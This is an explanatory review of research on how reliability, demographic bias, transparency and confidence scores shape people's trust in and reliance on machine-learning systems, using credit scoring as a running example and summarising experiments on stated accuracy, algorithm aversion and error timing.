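# How Reliability, Bias and Transparency Affect People's Trust in Machine-Learning Systems

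## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean, and how are they measured?

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from past examples and apply them to new cases. Banks use them to score loan applicants, hospitals use them in breast cancer screening, and chatbots are machine-learning systems too. In most of these settings, a person has to decide whether to believe the output and act on it. Research on trust in machine learning studies that decision. The field grew out of older work on autopilots and factory controls, and its main concern is whether people's trust matches the quality of the system they are using.

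*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses credit scoring to explain why the word "trust" applies to software at all. A loan officer might lean towards approving an application, then see that the bank's credit model recommends refusal. She stands to lose something if she follows a wrong score, because the bank then turns away a good customer or lends to one who defaults. On the paper's account, the question of trust arises only if she has something to lose and both knows and cares that she could lose it.

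What she does next may depend on three properties of the model. Reliability is how often its predictions are correct. Transparency is what she can learn about the model, which might be its accuracy, its estimate of how likely this score is to be right, or an explanation of why this applicant scored badly. Demographic bias is systematically different treatment, or different error rates, for groups defined by traits such as race, sex or age.

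A model can treat groups differently while having the same error rates for each, or the reverse, so each disparity has its own definition. *Demographic parity* holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. A model has *unequal error rates* when it makes a given mistake, such as refusing someone who would have repaid, more often in one group than in another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A model that makes no mistakes approves 60 men and 40 women, so its error rates are equal, at zero, but it violates demographic parity. If the model instead approves the 50 safest applicants in each group, it satisfies parity, but it refuses 10 men and no women who would have repaid, and approves 10 women and no men who will default. A loan officer can find a gap in approval rates by counting. Gaps in error rates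 are harder to see because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The bias people perceive in a system can therefore differ considerably from its actual bias.

The applicant also has a stake in the score, but she doesn't use the model. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) distinguishes a system's users, who knowingly work with it and can ignore it, from its subjects, who are affected by its output and usually cannot opt out. The applicant is a subject, so the credit model will score her even if she distrusts it completely. The literature the paper surveys focuses mainly on users. A user's trust can be seen in whether she follows the system's advice.

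### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Many later papers take their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that combined research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that follows from this attitude.

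Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, in a chain they take from social psychology. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The officer remembers the model getting several hard cases right, so she trusts it and intends to go by its score. She may trust it just as much but decide without it when the queue at her desk grows and the score takes four minutes to load, or when she feels surer than usual of her own reading of the file. It is just as common to follow advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser whom we distrust, but whose advice we follow because it still looks like the best choice available.

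Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. It differs from confidence calibration, which is how closely a system's own confidence scores match its results. Lee and See use the term "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capability, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Disuse overlaps with what later researchers call algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice when they would accept the same advice from a person.

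Two refinements in the same review matter for machine learning. *Resolution* is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Someone who trusts a 60% accurate system and a 95% accurate system almost equally has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. An officer whose trust is highly specific might trust the credit model on salaried applicants but doubt it on the self-employed.

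Lee and See also sort the information on which people base their trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliability clearly belongs to performance, and most transparency features supply information about process. Demographic bias is harder to classify. It can show up as worse performance for one group, but people may also take it as evidence about the designers' intentions, and it could then damage trust for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

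Trust can be calibrated even if the model's quality didn't cause it. If the officer trusts the model because head office paid a lot for it, and the model happens to be good, her trust matches its quality by luck. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness caused it, and unwarranted otherwise. Researchers can test which kind she has by making the model worse and checking whether her trust falls.

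According to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022), few researchers tested whether people's trust matched the quality of the model. Studies usually showed people an explanation, asked them to rate their trust, and counted an increase as success, without knowing how much people should have trusted the model. Miller argues that experimenters have to vary the system's quality deliberately, for instance by adding random noise to a classifier. A good explanation of a bad model should then lower people's trust in it.

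People also trust a system to do something in particular, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. Their example is a credit model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss but is more accurate for some groups than for others. A user who learns which groups it predicts better can reasonably trust it for those groups only. Learning about the unequal error rates helps this user decide which scores to follow, and need not lower her trust in all of them.

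### Answer, advice, answer again

Researchers mostly measure reliance with the judge-advisor system, an experiment psychologists first developed to study human advice. The participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the participant followed the AI or already agreed with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this sequence in some form.

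When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a participant estimates an applicant's chance of default at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 60%, and revises hers to 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it, and 0.5 that she moved halfway towards it. A weight of 0.75 is high by the standards of human advice, since *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. More importantly, it doesn't measure accuracy. If the applicant's real chance of default was 45%, the participant's first estimate was off by five percentage points and her revised estimate by ten.

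For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers measure reliance by counting decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. The switch fraction is the cleaner measure of influence, because the agreement fraction also includes cases where the person and the system chose the same answer independently.

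Laboratory switching rates from this design may understate how much a score influences people at work. A real loan officer often sees the score together with the file, without committing to an answer first. Someone who has just written down "approve" may hold on to that answer more firmly than someone who hasn't.

### Telling good reliance from bad

Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on a system, and high reliance on wrong advice is a failure. Following wrong advice is *overreliance*, rejecting right advice is *underreliance*, and *appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues turned this into two ratios:

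- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who judges advice perfectly scores 1 on each. They exclude cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer, because if all the answers are the same, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

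For example, suppose a participant decides 100 cases, each with two possible answers. She gets 70 right on her own, and the AI gets 80 right. Suppose also that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What she does | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | switches in 14 | 14 |
| Only the person | 10 | holds firm in 4 | 4 |
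| Neither | 10 | keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Her relative AI reliance is 14/20 = 0.70 and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. She finishes with 78 right, more than the 70 she got on her own but fewer than the AI's 80.

The older agreement and switch fractions would not show most of this. Her final answer matches the AI's in 90 of the 100 cases, and she switches in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Two other participants could have the same fractions but different final scores. One who switched in just 10 of the cases where only the AI was right, and in all 10 where only the AI was wrong, would score 70. One who switched in the 20 cases where switching helped and no others would score 90.

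The two ratios are best read together. Our participant switched to the AI's advice in 70% of the cases where it was right, but also in 60% of the cases where it was wrong, so she was only ten points more likely to follow right advice than wrong. The same comparison matters for the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures by asking 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Participants who saw advice without explanations kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.87% of the time, which the researchers read as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But those participants switched to wrong advice in the remaining 28.13% of cases and to right advice in only 29.59%, so they seldom changed their minds and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong.

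A single total can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the difference could be due to chance.

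Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the final score beats both the person alone and the AI alone, so a final score of 78 fails if the AI alone scores 80. This is a demanding standard, and whether it is the right one depends on the AI's errors. If the errors follow a pattern that a person can learn to spot, beating 80 is a reasonable goal. If they are random, the person can do no better than follow the AI every time, which gives a score of 80 and also fails. In earlier work on automation, by contrast, always following the machine counted as appropriate when the machine was right 99% of the time and the human 50% of the time. The two ratios seem more useful than Schemmer and colleagues' standard, since they at least show where the problem is.

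Researchers have not agreed on how to measure overreliance, and the choice of denominator can change the result a great deal. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which includes every case of wrong advice, even those where the person was already wrong. Another 10 used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and the other two used a scheme that sorts the AI's influence into beneficial and detrimental. On the traditional count, our participant ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 16 of 20 cases, an overreliance rate of 80%. On the Schemmer count, it is 6 of 10, or 60%. A further formula in the review's appendix divides by all 30 disagreements and gives 20%. Her behaviour is the same in all three calculations, so overreliance percentages from different experiments are comparable only if the researchers used the same denominator.

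### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Trust is an attitude, so researchers typically measure it by asking participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, for several reasons. People can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not both are right. They may also have to rely on a system they don't much trust. And a rating captures a broad impression, while people rely on a system case by case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people may look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they like its conclusion.

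Self-reported and behavioural measures are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An experiment can also change one measure without changing the other. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to the advice on hotel reviews, the rate at which people switched to correct advice rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

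Trust and accuracy are also measured in different units. The classifier in that experiment was 86% accurate on its own, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice participants saw was wrong. There is no way to convert points on a trust scale into percentages of right answers, so the experiment can't show whether 4.4 out of 7 is too much trust in an adviser that is right half the time. If the experimenter varies the quality of a system, ratings can show whether trust rises and falls with it, but not whether a given level of trust is correct.

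Miller recommends using questionnaires as well as measuring behaviour, because a tool that people use constantly while believing it untrustworthy is hardly a success. One of the behavioural tests he describes is the "trust fall" game, named after the exercise in which a person falls backwards and others catch them. Participants first get to know a machine. Then, before seeing its answer, they choose whether to give it a task or do the task themselves. Since they have no answer to agree or disagree with, their choice has to depend on what they think of the machine.

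Behavioural experiments also have weaknesses. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were laypeople, mostly crowd workers paid to do small online jobs. Few of them had training comparable to a loan officer's, or the same reasons to worry about a mistake. In 7 of the studies, the advice did not come from a real AI.

Surveys of real users avoid that artificiality but have a different problem. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people, mostly in their twenties, in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each chose one AI system they had used and rated statements about it. People who found their system more explainable and transparent said they understood it better, and those who said they understood it better trusted it more. Trust was more strongly associated with perceived accuracy (a standardised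 coefficient of 0.49) than with understanding (0.39). People who trusted their system more also felt that their trust was better calibrated (0.63), and those who felt this reported relying on the system more (0.60). The indirect association between explainability and reliance, through understanding, trust and perceived calibration, was very small (0.05).

This survey cannot show that explanations build understanding, which builds trust, which leads to sound reliance. It was cross-sectional, meaning that everyone answered all the questions at a single point in time, and the arrows in the model come from theory. Rehman points out that they could run backwards, because people who trust a system may come to feel that they understand it, and the experience of relying on it may produce the trust. A third factor could also influence several of the answers; for example, someone who is enthusiastic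 about AI in general might rate everything highly.

The survey also did not measure calibration in Lee and See's sense. Rehman did not record which kind of system each person had in mind or how accurate it was, so their trust could not be compared with the system's accuracy. The questionnaire measured only whether people *felt* that their trust fitted the system. This feeling was strongly linked to trust, which is a reason for caution. A user who rightly distrusts a poor system is well calibrated, so among people rating systems of mixed quality, there is no general reason for higher trust to go with better calibration. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. The link between felt calibration and reliance is also questionable, because one of the three calibration statements was "I rely on the system appropriately."

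## How do a stated accuracy figure and the errors people see affect trust?

People mostly learn how reliable a system is from the accuracy figure its developer gives or from watching it get answers right and wrong. The stated figure normally comes from testing the model on held-out data, which are past cases that the developer kept out of the training set. It can mislead if the cases in use differ from those in the test. For example, a bank that tested its credit model only on salaried applicants would learn little about its accuracy on the self-employed. Users see the model's results on the cases they handle, but they often see only a few.

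### A stated figure and a track record

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated the effects of stated and observed accuracy in three experiments with almost 3,800 online workers. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about both people, including how one had rated the other's attractiveness, sincerity and sense of fun, and guessed whether the rater wanted a second date. They then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. Their only feedback came after 20 dates, when a screen showed their own accuracy so far and the model's. At the end, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model during each half of the task.

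In the first experiment, some of the 1,994 participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, and the others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on held-out data. They picked 40 dates for which all four models gave the same results. Everyone therefore saw the same predictions, and only the stated accuracy differed. The predictions were right 80% of the time in the first half.

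Before the feedback screen, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people told 60%, 70% or nothing. A low figure had about the same effect as no figure. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched, 3.6% in agreement with the model and 4.9% in self-reported trust. After people saw that the model was right 80% of the time, these shares fell to 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.8%, though the effects were still statistically significant. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct final answer, but this made no detectable difference to their trust.

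The other two experiments varied the accuracy that people saw on the feedback screen.

| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | none, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | smaller, but still there |
| 2, first part | 757 in both parts | 60%, 90% | 55% | none detected |
| 2, second part | | 60%, 90% | 100% | still there |
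| 3 | 1,042 | 50%, 90% | 55%, 80%, 100% | still there at all three levels |

The third experiment also measured how the model's track record affected trust. All participants saw the same predictions in the second half, so any difference in their responses had to come from what they had read or seen earlier. People switched to the model's prediction more often if it had done well in the first half, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Agreement with the model and self-reported trust followed the same pattern.

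A record of 20 predictions is long enough to discredit some stated accuracy figures but not others. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so someone who reads "90%" and sees 80% has little reason to discard the figure. The same model would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20, so someone who reads "90%" and sees 55% should stop believing the figure, at least for cases like these. In the second experiment, people seem to have done so. But a stated figure can evidently keep some influence after the record has all but refuted it. A model that is right 60% of the time would also get all 20 right in less than one in 10,000 sets, yet people who had read "60%" still followed a perfect model less than people who had read "90%". In the third experiment, a stated 90% still raised trust above a stated 50% after a record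 of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap between the two figures made the effect easier to detect.

In the first experiment, trust rose after the feedback screen, even among people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw only 80%. Comparing the model's record with the stated figure should have lowered their trust. Yin and colleagues think people compared it with their own record instead. Only 3.4% of participants had matched the model's accuracy in the first half, so almost everyone saw that the model had done better than they had. In the second experiment, however, people who had read "90%" and saw 55% did not trust the model more, even if their own score was below 55%. Every participant saw the feedback screen, so this before-and-after comparison can't rule out that people simply deferred more as the task went on. The third experiment addressed this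 problem by randomly assigning the record each person saw.

### Making the percentage easier to understand

Nearly everyone in the first experiment would have scored higher if they had adopted all of the model's answers. By one later estimate, people who had read "90%" or "95%" agreed with the model in only about 80% of their final decisions, compared with 75% for people who had read no figure. Perhaps they didn't know how to interpret a percentage. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this idea in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* by explaining the figure with comparisons to familiar things.

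The study's 281 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a system that was correct on seven of them. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy to something about as reliable: a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

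Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies had a detectable effect on reliance, whether the researchers measured it by agreement, switching or the two ratios for appropriate reliance. Trust ratings did not change either. People's final decisions were right 54% of the time with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. All three groups would have been right 70% of the time if they had always followed the system.

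The analogies did affect how people felt about the information. On a five-point scale, participants rated the weather analogy 3.74 for usefulness and the train analogy 2.42. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well also said they understood the system better. The study did not test their actual understanding, and some people took the wrong message from the comparison. One wrote that weather forecasts are wrong most of the time. In a follow-up experiment, 248 people each saw analogies from several domains, and again these did not lead to appropriate reliance.

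He and colleagues suspect that people followed the system too little because they overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people who judged the same applications without advice got 43% right, worse than tossing a coin. This explanation fits the speed-dating results, where trust rose after people saw their own score next to the model's. The loan participants had no score of their own to compare with the 75%.

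The experiment is weaker evidence about stated accuracy in general, because it tested only one figure, 75%. That may be close to what people assume when they are given no figure. In the speed-dating study, stating 60% or 70% had about the same effect as stating no figure. A figure of 95% might have made a difference.

### Trust over repeated use

A feedback screen summarises 20 outcomes in one number, but in everyday use people see one outcome at a time. *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019) studied how trust develops from such single outcomes. Thirty people, mostly students, played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A monitor lit a red lamp when it classified a glass as faulty, and the participant decided whether to pass the glass or examine it. Participants couldn't see the glass, so they had only the lamp to guide them. After each decision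 they learned the glass's true condition, estimated the monitor's accuracy so far and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Each person judged 30 glasses with each of seven monitors, which were between 30% and 90% accurate.

After one glass, people trusted all the monitors about equally. By the fifth, the more accurate a monitor was, the more people trusted it on average, and after about 25 glasses their average trust had settled. Trust tended to grow in monitors that were at least 70% accurate and to shrink in the rest. Yu and colleagues call 70% a threshold, but it may only reflect people's initial trust, since they had all practised on a perfect monitor first.

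People's decisions were less well calibrated than their ratings. The lamp was the only information they had, so the best policy was to follow a monitor that was right more than half the time and do the opposite if it was right less often. Doing the opposite of a 30% accurate monitor gives the right answer 70% of the time. But in the last five glasses of each block, people who rated the monitor's accuracy at 21% to 30% still followed it 54% of the time.

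The conditions were also unusually good for learning. Each monitor's accuracy was constant, and people learned the correct answer within seconds. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, so she could use a credit model for a long time before seeing 25 clear outcomes.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People's trust may follow a system's average accuracy in the long run, but they may still react strongly to individual errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes often refused to use it, even when it outperformed them.

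In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions. Before the main task, one group saw how the model had done on 15 students, a second made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count in ten paid rounds, where each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

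People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in two studies in which 410 and 1,036 online participants ranked US states by their number of air passengers, and in a study of 354 people in which the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions. The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the air-passenger task. Of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it work, although the difference was not significant in the smaller air-passenger study.

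In the admissions study, people seemed to judge the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people with no experience and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 with no experience and 2.47 after 15 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had watched the model were about equally confident in it and in themselves. When people were equally confident in both, most chose the human.

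The admissions model missed by 23 percentiles on average, so the phrase "seeing an algorithm err" may understate how poor its predictions were. Those predictions would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means fewer than one in five came close enough to pay. People who expected more had good reason to lower their opinion of the model, but they were wrong to choose their own predictions instead, which would have earned $1.38.

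Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or earlier participants. The true weight was 164 pounds. Both labels were correct, because the algorithm averaged the earlier participants' guesses. People relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

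| What people estimated | People | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

A group of 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a mailing list on judgment and decision-making, predicted that people in the third experiment would prefer the human advice. In another experiment, 39 of the 52 people who could choose their adviser picked the algorithm over another participant.

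Participants preferred the algorithm's advice but gave it too little weight. Earlier research suggests that people should move their estimates about halfway towards the advice of one randomly chosen person, and usually further towards an average of many people's guesses. Participants moved less than halfway even when the advice was almost exactly right.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The people in the label experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had seen neither the model nor the human perform also chose the model more often. The main result of Dietvorst and colleagues concerns people who have seen an algorithm's errors, though later papers have often cited them as showing that people dislike algorithms in general.

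People's initial willingness to use an algorithm also seems to depend on the alternative. In most of the 2015 studies, people chose between the model and themselves, so the usual preference for one's own opinion may have counted against the model. Logg and colleagues repeated the air-passenger task with 403 people who saw no track record. Participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was someone else's. But a preference for one's own opinion can't fully explain algorithm aversion, because seeing the model's errors also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was a stranger.

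A third possibility is that people's preference for algorithms depends on the task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions and were hesitant to use them for tasks that seem subjective. This doesn't explain the disagreement between the two papers very well, since people in the label experiments preferred the algorithm even for predicting romantic attraction. The task may matter more when there is no correct answer to predict. Other studies have found that people would rather take book and film recommendations from friends than from software.

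Seeing errors doesn't always lower trust, either. In the speed-dating experiment, trust rose after people learned that the model had been wrong 20% of the time. The form of the feedback could explain why the admissions experiment turned out differently. The speed-dating participants saw two totals, and the model's was nearly always higher, while the admissions participants watched 15 predictions miss one by one and had to work out who had done better. Another possible reason is that the admissions participants had to commit to one forecaster for all ten rounds, while the speed daters could accept or reject each prediction separately. Neither paper tested these explanations.

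### When the error comes and what kind it is

Two systems with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) varied when an error happened and how serious it was. The 364 participants each saw 14 images with an AI classifier's verdict on each image. Half of the experimental groups played military operators looking for security risks, and the others played social media moderators protecting children. For most participants, the classifier raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. The control groups saw no errors.

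Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the last image was a severe false alarm, compared with 3.35 when it was a minor one. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

People can reasonably consider the severity of errors, which an accuracy figure ignores. A classifier that makes serious mistakes deserves less trust than one that makes minor mistakes equally often. Letting the timing of an error affect trust is harder to justify, because a classifier that gets 13 out of 14 images right is equally accurate whichever one it gets wrong. Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. An early error also leaves time for trust to recover. One participant who saw the first image misclassified called the classifier a bad tool at first and a "surprisingly really good" one by the end.

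These results need some caution because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, severity and timing each still had an effect, but the evidence that late errors do extra damage when they are severe became weaker (p = 0.08). The experiment also doesn't establish that higher stakes made people less forgiving. The researchers conclude that late, severe errors matter more in the military setting because the drop in trust was statistically significant only there. But compared with seeing no error, trust fell by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting, and the overall analysis found no significant difference between the two. The researchers measured trust only by questionnaire, and at least one earlier study of robots found that severe errors did more damage at the beginning.

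Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, looked at whether errors seem more acceptable on cases the model was never built to handle. They told 130 people that a model could recognise cats and dogs but no other animals. Participants checked its labels on five grids of 15 images, with 18 seconds per grid. Every grid contained five errors, all marked with a yellow border to show that the model's confidence was low. One group saw cats and dogs that the model had mislabelled, while the other saw squirrels and other small mammals labelled as cats or dogs.

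People who saw the model fail on unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of how it worked higher than people who saw it fail on cats and dogs (3.18 against 2.85 out of 5). Some of them correctly said that it made errors because it had never learned about other animals. The second group had to guess at reasons such as the lighting or the breed. But the two groups rated the model's performance and purpose similarly, and were about equally willing to rely on it.

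The group with the unfamiliar animals was also slightly faster at correcting errors but corrected fewer of them, 4.25 out of five per grid compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent because the model's warnings made so much sense, but add that such a small difference could be due to chance. If the complacency is real, people might check less carefully when they can explain an error, even if they don't say they trust the model more.

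### What people infer from one failure

A credit model does only one job, so its past errors are fairly direct evidence about its future ones. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so someone who sees it fail at arithmetic has to decide whether its legal advice is also less reliable. They need to judge how far to trust it for each kind of task, which Lee and See call specificity.

People seem to find it difficult to learn what an AI does well and what it does badly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be strongly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. They never formed an accurate picture of its strengths and weaknesses, and they tended to overestimate how well it would do compared with themselves. If people think of a system as generally good or generally bad, one failure can lower their trust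 in it in areas where it does well, and one success can raise their trust in areas where it does badly.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Some participants explained why they had or hadn't changed their minds. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question". Another thought that a question was "just math", so the model "should know" the answer. A third noticed that both questions could be looked up online, and concluded that the model would do badly on the second as well.

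This reasoning works well for people. Someone who can't add two fractions probably can't solve a differential equation. But the questions that are hard for a language model are not always the ones that people find hard, so its failure on an easy question may be much weaker evidence of how it will do on harder ones. A user who judges the model as she would a person could give up on it when it would have handled the hard question well. She could also see it solve a hard problem and stop checking its answers to easy ones.

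There is more direct evidence that errors on easy tasks damage a system's reputation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate if its errors came on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss found a similar effect. These results concern how accurate people think a system is, which may not determine how much they use it. The 2026 paper predicted that errors on easy tasks would also reduce use, because they are more surprising and leave users less sure how the system will do in future. Its experiment measured use by how much people bid to use the system. The paper also registered a prediction that moving errors from hard tasks to easy ones would reduce bids at least as much as adding two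 more errors.

Most experiments on accuracy and trust have given people advice in a fixed form, such as a yes-or-no prediction or a single number. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that a conversation gives people much more to judge the advice by, which could help or mislead them. Users can ask follow-up questions and discover that a chatbot lacks the relevant knowledge, but its answers may also persuade them through rhetoric, emotional language or appeals to authority.

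## Do confidence scores and hedged wording help people judge single answers?

A loan officer who knows that her bank's credit model is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which of its predictions to doubt. A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right, so it can differ from one applicant to the next. If the scores are reliable, she can accept most of the model's predictions and spend her time on the doubtful ones.

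### Calibration and discrimination

To help people judge single answers, confidence scores need both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the scores match how often the model is right, and discrimination means that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Suppose a model gives each of 100 predictions a score of 80%, and 80 of them are right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a user learns nothing from them beyond the model's overall accuracy, because right and wrong predictions get the same score.

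Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For calibration, the usual measure is the expected calibration error. It groups answers by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here are three imaginary models, each right on 80 of 100 applications:

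| Model | Scores | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 answers (80 right) | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 96% on 50 answers (48 right), 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 99% on the 80 right answers, 90% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Model C's scores are badly miscalibrated, but an officer who worked out the pattern could catch every mistake by rejecting anything scored at 90%.

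Model B is closer to what people get in practice, but it is harder to use. Its low-scoring answers are still right 64% of the time, so the officer should overrule them only if she would be right more often on those same cases. If she gets 35 of the 50 right, the bank ends up with 83 correct decisions. If she gets 28 right, it ends up with 76, fewer than the 80 it would get by following the model every time.

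### Better-calibrated trust, same decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) encountered this problem in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, given eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more, first giving an answer and then choosing between it and the model's. The researchers picked eight cases from each ten-point band of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Half the workers saw the model's confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated.

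Seeing confidence scores affected when people followed the model. Workers who saw no score switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw scores switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when people had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction.

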